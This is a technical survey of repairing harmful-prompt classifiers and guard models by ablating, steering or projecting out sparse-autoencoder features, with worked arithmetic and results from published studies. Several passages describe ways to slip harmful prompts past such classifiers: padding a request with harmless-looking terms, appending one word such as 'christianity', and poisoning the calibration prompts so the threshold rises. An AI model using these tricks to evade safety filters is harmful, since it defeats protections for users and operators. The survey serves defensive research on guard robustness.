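Clamping sets a feature's activity to a chosen value c, so it can raise the activity on some prompts and lower it on others. With c = 1, an activity of 0 rises to 1 and an activity of 2 falls to 1. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) avoids clamping for this reason. An engineer who only wants to limit a feature can cap it at c instead, which leaves any activity below c unchanged.

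Steering adds the same multiple of a direction to every prompt's activations. For a linear probe, this adds the same constant to every score, so the ranking of prompts stays the same and steering is equivalent to moving the probe's threshold. In a guard with more layers after the steered one, the same change can affect two prompts' scores differently, so steering could in principle improve the ranking.

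The strength α needs tuning. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried values up to 20 on features related to refusal in several chat models. The median feature needed a strength of 3 to 5 to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. At one layer they discarded about 24% of the results because the steered text had degenerated, for instance into endless repetition. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because ablation has no strength to tune.

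Projection removes everything that h has along a direction, whereas ablation removes only the amount z_j that the SAE assigns to the feature. The difference includes the overlap with other features and part of e. To remove a subspace of several directions, the engineer uses

h' = h − Σ_k (h·u_k) u_k

where the u_k are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. SAE directions generally aren't perpendicular, so the engineer has to convert them into such a set first, or the formula will subtract their overlap more than once. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) uses both operations. It sets SAE features to zero to validate its choice of features, and projects along their directions when the model is running.

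### Acting only under a condition

All of these changes can be made conditional. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes one such rule, Conditional Activation Steering, which adds a steering vector only if

cos(h, v_cond) > τ

Here v_cond is a direction that marks the kind of prompt to change, and τ is a threshold set by hand. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the on/off rule with a steering strength that varies with the input. *GAPS* (2026) controls steering separately for each entry of the activation vector.

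An engineer could address the false positives on "kill a Python process" by reducing the weight of a violence feature only when a computing feature is active. Requests without computing content would keep their old scores. But the condition is itself a small classifier, with its own false positives and false negatives. If the engineer fits it to labelled prompts, part of the repair is a form of retraining.

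### An invented example

The arithmetic of an invented classifier shows why a repair needs several tests. The classifier has three features and flags any prompt that scores at least 0.5. The weights are +2.0 for a violent verb, −0.6 for a computing command and +0.5 for a request for steps, and the constant is −1.0.

For "How do I kill a frozen process?" the three activities are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.0, so the log-odds are

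2.0 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.0

and the score is 0.73, a false positive. The table gives this prompt and two harmful ones, before and after two possible repairs to the first weight.

| Prompt | Activities | Original score | Weight zeroed | Weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a frozen process?" (harmless) | 1.2, 1.5, 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Violent request (harmful) | 1.5, 0, 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
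| Milder request (harmful) | 0.4, 0, 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Zeroing the weight corrects the false positive but makes the classifier miss both harmful requests. Halving it gives the right result on the first two prompts, but the third, a harmful request, falls just below the threshold and is missed. An engineer who checked only the first two would think the change had fully worked.

A flagged prompt stays flagged if its margin above the threshold is larger than the amount the repair removes. The violent request had a margin of 2.5 in log-odds and lost 1.5 when the weight was halved, so it stayed flagged. The milder request had a margin of 0.3 and lost 0.4, so it was no longer flagged. The prompts most at risk are therefore harmful ones that the classifier barely caught before the repair, and a test set of blatant threats would not include them.

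If the engineer instead leaves the verb weight alone and changes the computing weight from −0.6 to −1.4, all three verdicts are correct. The harmless question scores 0.45, and the two harmful requests keep their scores because neither activates the computing feature.

Suppose a fourth prompt asks for a command to kill the alarm process on a hospital monitor, and it has the same three activities as the question about the frozen process. The original classifier flagged it, but the repaired one passes it. No choice of weights can separate these two prompts, because the classifier receives identical inputs for both. The engineer would need another feature, perhaps one for medical equipment or for sabotage.

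### Corrected and broken counts

The basic results of a test are the number of errors the repair corrects (the corrected count) and the number of right decisions it breaks (the broken count). On the three prompts in the table, zeroing the weight corrects one and breaks two, and halving it corrects one and breaks one. Accuracy alone would not show the effect of halving, because it is two out of three both before and after.

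The engineer should count errors on harmful and harmless prompts separately, because test sets rarely have the same mix as real traffic. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts of each type, and a repair stops the classifier from flagging 20 harmless prompts but makes it miss 20 harmful ones it used to catch. Overall accuracy on the test set stays the same. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, the same rates mean about 20,000 fewer false alarms and 20 more missed attacks each day. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

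A difference between small counts can also arise by chance. If a repair were equally likely to correct or break each decision it changes, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time. The number of prompts with unchanged verdicts does not affect this comparison.

### What to compare the repair with

A repair might work simply because it disturbs the classifier. To check this, the engineer applies the same change to random features. A random SAE feature is inactive on most prompts, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. The control features therefore need to be active on the test prompts and produce changes of similar size.

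The control may still correct the original errors. In Fomin's ARIA example, removing any one of ten features would have reversed the verdict. It is therefore more useful to compare how many new errors each change introduces for every error it corrects.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, show why the engineer also needs results without any intervention. They steered the chat model Qwen3-4B with a refusal feature and with a random feature, and measured how often it refused prompts from XSTest.

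| Steering | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 3.2% |
| Random feature | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Refusal feature | 95.0% | 51.6% |

Changing the refusal feature seems to raise correct refusals by 93 percentage points compared with changing a random feature. Compared with the unmodified model, the gain is only 26.5 points, and the changed model also refuses about half of the safe prompts. He et al. take the collapse in correct refusals under the random feature as confirmation that the choice of feature is critical, but it also means that the random feature was far from a neutral baseline.

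Random changes aren't always so destructive. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) limited steering to strengths at which the text did not degenerate. At those strengths, random directions moved scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the typical significant side effect of a real direction was 0.20 to 0.25.

The layer at which a control acts matters as well as its size. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared ablating SAE features with steering along an ordinary refusal direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the SAE method seemed to change behaviour more for the same total disturbance, but it acted at one layer while the steering acted at all of them. When Luo and colleagues confined the steering to the same layer, steering changed behaviour more.

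They also found that strong ablations could produce incoherent text that an automated judge labelled unsafe. Similarly, a repaired guard's probability of "unsafe" could fall because the guard has stopped producing either verdict, rather than because it now classifies the prompt as safe. The engineer can check for this by confirming that the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" still add up to nearly 1.

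Controls can also show that a loss of accuracy is specific to the directions removed. Fomin removed 16 directions that helped to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and the probe's accuracy on datasets left out of its training fell by 1.75 percentage points. Ten random projections of the same size changed it by only 0.02 points on average. This suggests that the removed directions overlap with the ones the probe needs to detect harm.

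### Prompts from other sources

A fair test needs prompts independent of those used to choose the feature, and a random split of one dataset may not provide them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for changing a guard's written categories, which would suit feature repairs equally well. Developers use a discovery pool to propose changes and separate pools to decide whether to accept them. They keep near-duplicates, related conversations and variants of the same attack together in the same pool. Otherwise, an engineer could repair a feature using "kill a Python process" and then test the repair on "kill a Java process".

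A test that uses new wording from the same source may still be too easy. Fomin found that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When he left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the pooled AUC was 0.912. Ordinary cross-validation could similarly overstate how well a repair works.

Testing each dataset separately can also reveal damage that doesn't show in the average. Fomin's projection lowered overall accuracy by only 1.75 points, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34.4 on a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools.

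### Comparison with moving the threshold

The easiest alternative to a feature repair is to move the threshold. On the three prompts in the invented example, raising the threshold to 0.75 has the same result as halving the verb's weight and keeping the threshold at 0.5: the harmless question passes, the violent request is still flagged, and the milder request is missed.

However, the repair has changed the ranking. Originally the harmless question scored 0.73 and the milder harmful request 0.57, so no threshold could get both right. After the repair they score 0.45 and 0.48, and a threshold of 0.46 gets all three prompts right. The engineer would need new prompts to test that threshold, because it was chosen by looking at the answers for these three.

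For a fair comparison, the engineer therefore uses one set of harmless prompts to choose a threshold for each version of the classifier, so that both have the same false-positive rate, say 1%, and then compares their recall on a separate set. If the repaired version doesn't catch more harmful prompts, the original classifier with a new threshold would have done as well.

Fomin's probe gives a rough baseline for judging a feature repair. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut that by 3.1 percentage points, but it also cut the share of jailbreaks caught by 11.7 points and the share of harmful requests caught by 5. A feature repair that reduced false positives by the same amount would be worth having if it caused a smaller drop in attacks caught.

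Resetting the threshold also takes little data. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while they replaced the underlying language model. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, even though the AUC in their main tests never moved by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

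A feature repair can shift scores in the same way as a model update, so the old threshold may no longer work even if the AUC is unchanged. The stored prompts used to set a new threshold also have to be trustworthy. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts that the probe scored highly, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### What a clean test can rule out

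Suppose the engineer tests 300 prompts that the classifier used to get right, and the repair breaks none of them. If the true breakage rate is p, the chance of seeing no breakages in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 300 the limit is 1%. A repair that breaks one correct decision in a hundred would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time, so the engineer can't confidently rule that rate out.

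At a million prompts a day, that 1% limit still allows about 10,000 new errors a day. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the engineer would need about 300,000 tests without a breakage. The limit is also higher for each type of prompt considered separately. If half of the 300 tests use harmful prompts and half use harmless ones, the limit for each type is 2%.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the traffic. Three hundred prompts made from 30 templates may provide little more evidence than 30 prompts, for which the limit is 10%. Attackers violate the second assumption by searching for wording that gets through, so a low breakage rate on ordinary harmful prompts is weak evidence of how often attackers will succeed.

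Logged traffic makes large tests easier to run, because finding changed verdicts requires no labels. The engineer can run the old and repaired classifiers on a million logged prompts and list those whose verdicts differ. If there are 2,000, reviewers need to label only those, or a sample of them, to estimate how many verdicts the repair corrected and how many it broke across the whole log. This won't reveal breakages on attacks that are absent from the log, so the engineer still needs a dedicated set of harmful prompts.

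### Predicting side effects

If a guard has more layers after the changed feature, the only sure way to learn the change's effect is to run the guard with the change in place. Several researchers in 2026 tried to predict the results of steering from measurements on the unmodified model, but all of them studied language models' outputs and internal features, not a safety classifier's verdicts.

Khan and colleagues studied how strongly an engineer would have to push each feature and found that features with many close neighbours among the SAE's directions tended to need a weaker push. The strongest rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.55, on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was no more than 0.27 in magnitude. Crowding helped rank the features by required strength but hardly predicted the actual strength needed. They left side effects for later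 work.

Duan measured side effects for 300 features in each of four language models. He added each feature's direction at the last token and recorded whether the output changed consistently across texts and how many features changed at a later layer (or, if that wasn't possible, at a related point in the network). He then tried to predict both results from properties of the feature, such as how crowded its direction is, how often it is active alongside others, and which output words it makes more likely.

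The predictions beat those based only on how often a feature is active, but their practical value varied between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the features that Duan's method predicted to be clean moved 0.209 later features per unit of effect, compared with 0.281 for those it predicted to be messy, but they were not significantly more consistent across texts. On Pythia-70M, the features predicted to be clean were more consistent but did not move significantly fewer later features. The most informative property also differed between the models.

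In GPT-2, more crowded features tended to disturb more of the later features (a correlation of 0.47). This fits Khan and colleagues' explanation for easy steering, which is that pushing along one direction also pushes its close neighbours. A feature that is easy to steer may therefore be a poor choice for a narrow repair, although the two results come from different models.

Ong and colleagues measured changes in behaviour instead of internal features. They steered three chat models along directions for up to 52 behaviours, such as concision and refusal, and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Each direction significantly changed about 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

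This means that low cosine similarity between two directions doesn't show that they won't interfere, though it is a popular shortcut for checking. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict when two directions have opposite effects on each other. Even the best variant explained at most 23% of the variation, and a steering direction with low similarity to the refusal direction was no less likely to affect refusal.

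Their own forecast uses a matrix W, fitted on ordinary text, that estimates how activations at the steered layer carry through to a later one. If v_i is the steering direction and r_j is a probe for behaviour j at the later layer, the predicted side effect is

M_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size. A baseline that used only which behaviours tend to change under any steering identified the largest effects more accurately.

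An engineer repairing a guard could adapt this method by replacing r_j with a probe for each category of harm, then first test the categories where the method predicts a drop in detection. The engineer would still need to test the categories predicted to be safe, because even among the strongest predictions, 22% to 32% have the wrong sign.

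## Has switching off features repaired other classifiers?

The best evidence that switching off features can repair a classifier comes from work unrelated to chatbots, on classifiers of reviews, photographs and professional biographies. The most successful attempt removed a gender bias almost completely, but the researchers also refitted the classifier's final layer afterwards, a limited form of retraining. On one of their two models, most of the improvement came from the refitting.

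### Judging features from word clouds

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), an early version of the idea, let people switch off the hidden features of a text classifier. The classifiers were convolutional networks, an older design that detects short sequences of words. Each had only 30 features, and each feature was a single unit in the last hidden layer rather than an SAE direction.

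For each feature, the researchers drew a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activated it most, such as "love love" and "loves his". Ten crowdworkers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested. If the majority disagreed with the way the classifier used the feature, the researchers disabled it with a mask on the final layer:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f holds the 30 feature values, W and b are the final layer's weights and constants, and Q is a table, initially all ones, that multiplies W entry by entry. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes that feature from every class's score. The researchers then froze the rest of the network and retrained the final layer on the original data, so their results combine the effect of disabling features with the effect of refitting the weights on the remaining features.

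Their first experiment tested whether people could judge features from word clouds. They trained networks on just 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and used the crowdworkers' scores to sort the features into a top, middle and bottom ten. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision (the share of texts assigned to a class that belong there) with recall and averages the result over the classes. Disabling the top ten features lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, and disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.710. Disabling the bottom ten raised it to 0.743, but scores varied by about 0.04 between training runs, so that gain is small. On product reviews, disabling the bottom ten slightly lowered the score. So the crowdworkers could tell useful features from poor ones, but removing the poor ones did not clearly help.

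The ranking also failed on a bidirectional LSTM, a different kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions. On the restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features ranked in the middle did more damage than disabling the ten ranked highest. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect their word clouds did not describe these features accurately.

Another experiment tested classifiers on texts from new sources. One classifier had learned to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, partly by recognising names, such as Keith and Gregg, that happened to appear in the atheism posts. Another had been trained on clothing reviews to recognise positive ones. One of its features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews but are not a reason for the rating.

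| Task | Features disabled (average) | Test texts | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism or Christianity | 14.33 | Same source | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Atheism or Christianity | 14.33 | Web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Positive or negative review | 6 | Same source | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Positive or negative review | 6 | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Positive or negative review | 6 | Mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

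Each repair made its classifier slightly worse on its own source and better on the others. Removing a shortcut should have this effect, because the shortcut helps on the source where the classifier learned it. An engineer who tested only on that source would have rejected both repairs. The gain on other sources was substantial only for the religion classifier, which had the more obvious shortcut.

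The remaining experiment examined gender bias using two datasets. In the first, the classifier had to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. The researchers measured bias as the sum of the differences between each gender's error rate and the overall error rate. They disabled about 11 of the 30 features based on the crowdworkers' answers, which reduced this sum from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

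However, many of the remaining features responded to gender and occupation together, as in "she supervises nursing students". The researchers asked one annotator to disable every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, even if the phrases were also about the job. This removed 12 features on average and reduced the gaps further, to 0.118 and 0.085. Macro F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.933, a small drop given the reduction in bias. The researchers didn't test disabling 12 random features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on which features were chosen.

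### Correcting one error at a time

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) simplified the final layer of their classifiers before debugging them. Their main image classifier, a ResNet-50, calculates 2,048 features for each photograph, and its final layer weighs all of them to score each ImageNet class. They fitted a new final layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving 20 to 30 features per class. Accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

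The sparse layer was easier to understand. When people saw five of a class's features and had to guess which of three photographs the classifier would score highest for that class, they were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original layer. Guessing at random would be right 33% of the time.

Wong and colleagues then found that they could correct over 30% of the sparse layer's mistakes by setting a single feature to zero. Since the layer misclassified about 28% of photographs, this amounts to more than 8% of all photographs. People could often see why the feature had been active. Annotators said its pattern was present in about 71% of the misclassified photographs, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

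This result is weaker evidence for feature repair than it may seem, because the researchers already knew these photographs were misclassified. They could choose a different feature to switch off for each one and leave the classifier unchanged for every other photograph. Someone running the classifier doesn't know which of its decisions are wrong, so a repair has to apply the same rule to all inputs, including those where the feature contributes to a correct decision. The 30% figure includes only the errors that were corrected, not the correct decisions that such a rule might break.

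As in Fomin's ARIA example, removing any of several other features might have reversed the same verdict. The annotators' comparison with random features tested only whether people recognised the pattern, so it doesn't show whether zeroing a random feature would also have corrected the error.

Wong and colleagues use the finding mainly to diagnose errors. In one of their examples, a feature for red tips led the classifier to label images as maracas. To correct this, they suggest ordinary retraining with added photographs of maracas without red tips.

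### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues came closer to a general repair with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, where a classifier that had learned only gender would be right half the time.

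The classifier was a linear layer, or head, on top of a language model's activations, averaged over the tokens of the biography. They built one version on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. SHIFT then had four steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate which SAE features, across the layers of the model, had the most effect on the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. This gave 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
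2. Read the texts that activate each feature most, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the profession. The researchers kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN", and rejected one that responds to female-related words and makes words like "husband" more likely.
3. Set the rejected features to zero. The researchers rejected 55 of the 67 features in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma.
4. Optionally, fit the linear head again on the same biased biographies, using activations from the model with those features removed.

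The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is the share of biographies for which the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four that the classifier gets wrong most often.

| Version | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
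|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Rejected features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Same, with head refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Keyword-based probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
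| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With the head refitted, both classifiers performed about as well as ones trained on balanced data, although SHIFT had used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect. Ablating neurons worked much less well than SHIFT, even though the researchers used the balanced labels to choose them, because the neurons most involved in predicting gender also helped to predict profession.

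People chose which features to switch off nearly as well as a method that used balanced labels. On Pythia, the two choices gave the same profession accuracy, and the human choice did better on the worst group. On Gemma, the human choice gave a profession accuracy about 5 percentage points lower.

A simpler method, the keyword-based probe, also did well. It compares each biography with 20 words chosen in advance, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and learns to classify from those similarities alone. Without refitting, SHIFT was better than this probe on Pythia but far worse on Gemma. With refitting, it was better on both. The probe requires someone to list relevant concepts in advance, whereas SHIFT requires people to recognise irrelevant ones when they see them.

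Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals without knowing beforehand what they are. Their experiment doesn't fully test that claim, because the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. They also used the balanced set to choose the layer for the Gemma classifier, picking the one where the original classifier generalised worst to leave the most room for improvement.

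### How much of the repair was refitting?

In a later study, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, measure a repair by the share of the lost accuracy that it recovers:

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

Each A is an accuracy on the balanced set, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the intended label directly. The formula gives 0.86 for ablation alone on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma, using the profession accuracies in the table. Refitting the head raises both to about 1.

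Refitting the head helps because, when gender alone predicts the label, the original training can give the profession features small or badly balanced weights. Ablation removes the gender signal but leaves those weights unchanged. Refitting on the same biased biographies then has to rely on the profession features, since little usable information about gender remains.

On Gemma, part of the problem may have been a badly placed threshold. Because the four groups are of equal size, the average accuracy on male nurses and female professors equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points, or 74.5% after ablation. The worst group has an accuracy of 50%, and it must be one of these two, because if it were male professors or female nurses, the same arithmetic would put the other group in that pair above 100%. The classifier was therefore right on about 50% of one group and 99% of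 the other, which suggests that it now favoured one profession regardless of gender. If so, a new threshold might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without refitting all the weights, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT by replacing the human judge with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended it from biographies to product reviews. They report that ablation again removed the unwanted signal from classifiers on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. With newer types of SAE, they needed only one SAE, rather than one for each of many places in the network. Marks and Rager worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication.

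The automated judge agreed only moderately with human labels, even after the researchers adjusted its instructions. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.44 for whether a feature related to gender and 0.58 for whether it related to profession. The researchers also tried choosing features without a judge, by training a probe to predict the unwanted concept and ablating the features that contributed most to its predictions. This is faster and gave similar results, but it requires labels for the unwanted concept, which SHIFT was designed to do without.

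This version became a standard test of SAEs called Spurious Correlation Removal. It is one of eight evaluations that *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied to more than 200 SAEs. The test ablates between 5 and 500 features. The researchers chose ablation because it is stricter than steering. Steering a few features may change an answer even if many others represent the same concept, whereas ablation removes the concept only if it covers all of them. The test does not refit the biased probe after the ablation (*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, 2026), so the score measures what switching off features achieves without retraining.

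*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the test on a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Ablating ten features recovered only 17% of the lost accuracy, and ablating 500 recovered just 35%. The test used a different layer and different data from SHIFT's, but the results also suggest that ablation alone only partly repairs a classifier on this model.

Chanin also argues that the test is a poor way to rank SAEs. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations whose true features he knew, and compared them with a perfect dictionary made from those features. With the usual ten features ablated, 11 of the 35 scored higher than the perfect dictionary. With 500 ablated, better SAEs tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64). He recommends that researchers stop using the test. A high score on this benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose an SAE for a repair, and a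 low score may partly reflect faults in the test.

### Abusive language was harder

The other half of the *FIND* study on gender bias is the closest of these experiments to harm detection. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers to detect racist and sexist abuse in a dataset where texts about women were disproportionately labelled abusive. As with the biographies, they first followed the crowdworkers' judgements and then asked one annotator to disable every feature that involved a gendered word.

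| Version | Features disabled (average) | Macro F1 | F1 on abusive texts | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.682 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Crowdworkers' choice | 12 | 0.770 | 0.671 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Strict annotator's choice | 18 | 0.743 | 0.614 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The crowdworkers' choices made the bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the crowdworkers reasonably kept them as evidence of abuse. The gap may have widened because the refitted final layer relied more on these mixed features once others were switched off, though the researchers didn't test this.

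The strict annotator's choices reduced the bias, but they disabled 60% of the features and lowered F1 on abusive texts by 0.068. The reduction was also too small to be statistically significant relative to both other versions. When the researchers tested the same classifiers on Wikipedia comments, the crowdworkers' choices again increased the bias, and the strict annotator's choices left the false-positive gap close to its original value.

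In the biographies, removing the feature for "she supervises nursing students" does little harm if other features can still identify a nurse. But in sexist abuse, the reference to women is often part of what makes the text abusive, so a classifier that ignores it will miss some of the abuse.

Wong and colleagues also studied abusive language, using the text encoder BERT, and found that retraining can fail too. Their first classifier treated words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. These words made up 27% of the word clouds for the features that its sparse layer used to detect toxic comments. In a second classifier, which its developers had trained to reduce this bias, identity words stopped counting towards toxicity and instead made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against it.

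To confirm this, Wong and colleagues took toxic comments that the second classifier had correctly flagged and added "christianity" at the end. The classifier with the sparse layer then passed 74.4% of them, and the one with the original final layer passed 62.2%. The three examples they print had initial scores of only 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold, so a small drop was enough to change the result. Even so, the test shows that retraining had reversed the bias instead of removing it. The researchers found the problem by inspecting features, but they did not repair it by disabling those features.

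### Does harm detection meet the same conditions?

The successful repairs removed a concept that people had identified in advance and that should not have affected the answer. *FIND* instructed crowdworkers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class, and in SHIFT's balanced biographies, gender did not predict profession. Some shortcuts in a safety classifier may be similar, such as a formatting habit found only in one training dataset. Violent vocabulary is different because it is more common in harmful prompts than in harmless ones.

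Suppose a violence feature is active on 60% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. Its presence multiplies the odds of harm by 12, which adds ln 12, or about 2.5, to the log-odds. If no other feature carries the same information, ablating this one discards that evidence. In SHIFT's balanced set, by contrast, the same proportion of professors and nurses are female. The corresponding ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a classifier discards no evidence by ignoring gender.

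Judging a feature's relevance is also harder. Most people can say whether a feature for words like "husband" should help to identify a nurse. It is less obvious whether a roleplay feature should count towards harm, since people use roleplay both for jailbreaks and for ordinary fiction. The answer depends on the operator's policy and the rest of the prompt, so keeping or rejecting the feature for every prompt may be wrong.

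People could also have to inspect many more features. They looked at 30 per network in *FIND* and at 67 and 46 in SHIFT. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues already considered the 768 final features of a standard BERT model a heavy burden, and an SAE like Fomin's has far more. Attribution would shorten the list, but the ARIA example suggests that a single verdict can depend on dozens of features.

Like the classifiers in these experiments, a probe has a linear final layer that an engineer can refit with little compute. Llama Guard has no separate classification layer, because it generates its verdict through the same output layer as the rest of its text. The Gemma result suggests this difference could matter a lot, since ablation without refitting left the classifier at chance on one group.

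An engineer would also need an equivalent of the balanced test set. For violent vocabulary, that means harmless prompts that contain it and harmful prompts that don't. XSTest supplies harmless prompts of this kind, but the harmful ones have to cover many sorts of harm in indirect language. SHIFT's repairs didn't require biographies of male nurses or female professors, but the researchers needed them to confirm that the repairs had worked.

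Finally, nobody wrote the biographies to deceive a classifier, whereas people who send harmful prompts can look for whatever a repaired classifier now treats as evidence of harmlessness and add it. If an engineer stops a classifier from flagging "kill a Python process" by giving computing terms more weight as evidence of harmlessness, an attacker could add a few of those terms to a harmful request. Wong and colleagues got toxic comments through in a similar way, by adding one word.

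## What has feature analysis found inside harmful-prompt detectors?

Harmful-prompt detectors contain shortcuts much like the gender shortcut in SHIFT's profession classifier. Fomin searched for them in the most detail. Between 28% and 44% of the 50 features with the largest weights in a probe lost more than half their weight when one dataset was left out of training. But switching those features off hardly changed how well the probe worked on new data.

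### Testing on a dataset left out of training

Fomin's 18 datasets differ in format as well as content. One contains only harmless emails from the company Enron. Another, Mosscap, contains attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. All are harmful, and all include the same system message about a secret password. For most tests, Fomin merges the smallest dataset into Mosscap, leaving 17. Six of these contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones.

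In those eleven datasets, any feature that identifies the source also predicts the label. A probe could flag every prompt with the secret-password message, pass everything that looks like an office email, and score well without detecting any harm. Ordinary cross-validation can't reveal this, so Fomin also tested probes on each dataset after training them only on the others. The table gives the AUC for probes on four chat models.

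| Chat model | Ordinary cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, a randomly chosen harmless prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmful one 0.4% of the time in the ordinary test and 8.8% on a new dataset.

The problem also occurs in datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts. On jayavibhav, which is half harmful and half harmless, the probe labelled 94.5% of prompts correctly when its training data included other prompts from that dataset, but only 69.1% when it didn't. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, accuracy dropped by just 1.2 percentage points. The average drop across five mixed datasets was 12.5 points. This average excludes a sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are harmful.

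### Which features are shortcuts?

To find the features responsible, Fomin trained a probe on SAE features and compared its weights with those of probes trained without one of the datasets. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

Retention near 1 means the probe gives the feature about the same weight whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means nearly all the weight depends on one dataset, and a negative value means the weight changed sign. An invented example with three datasets shows the calculation.

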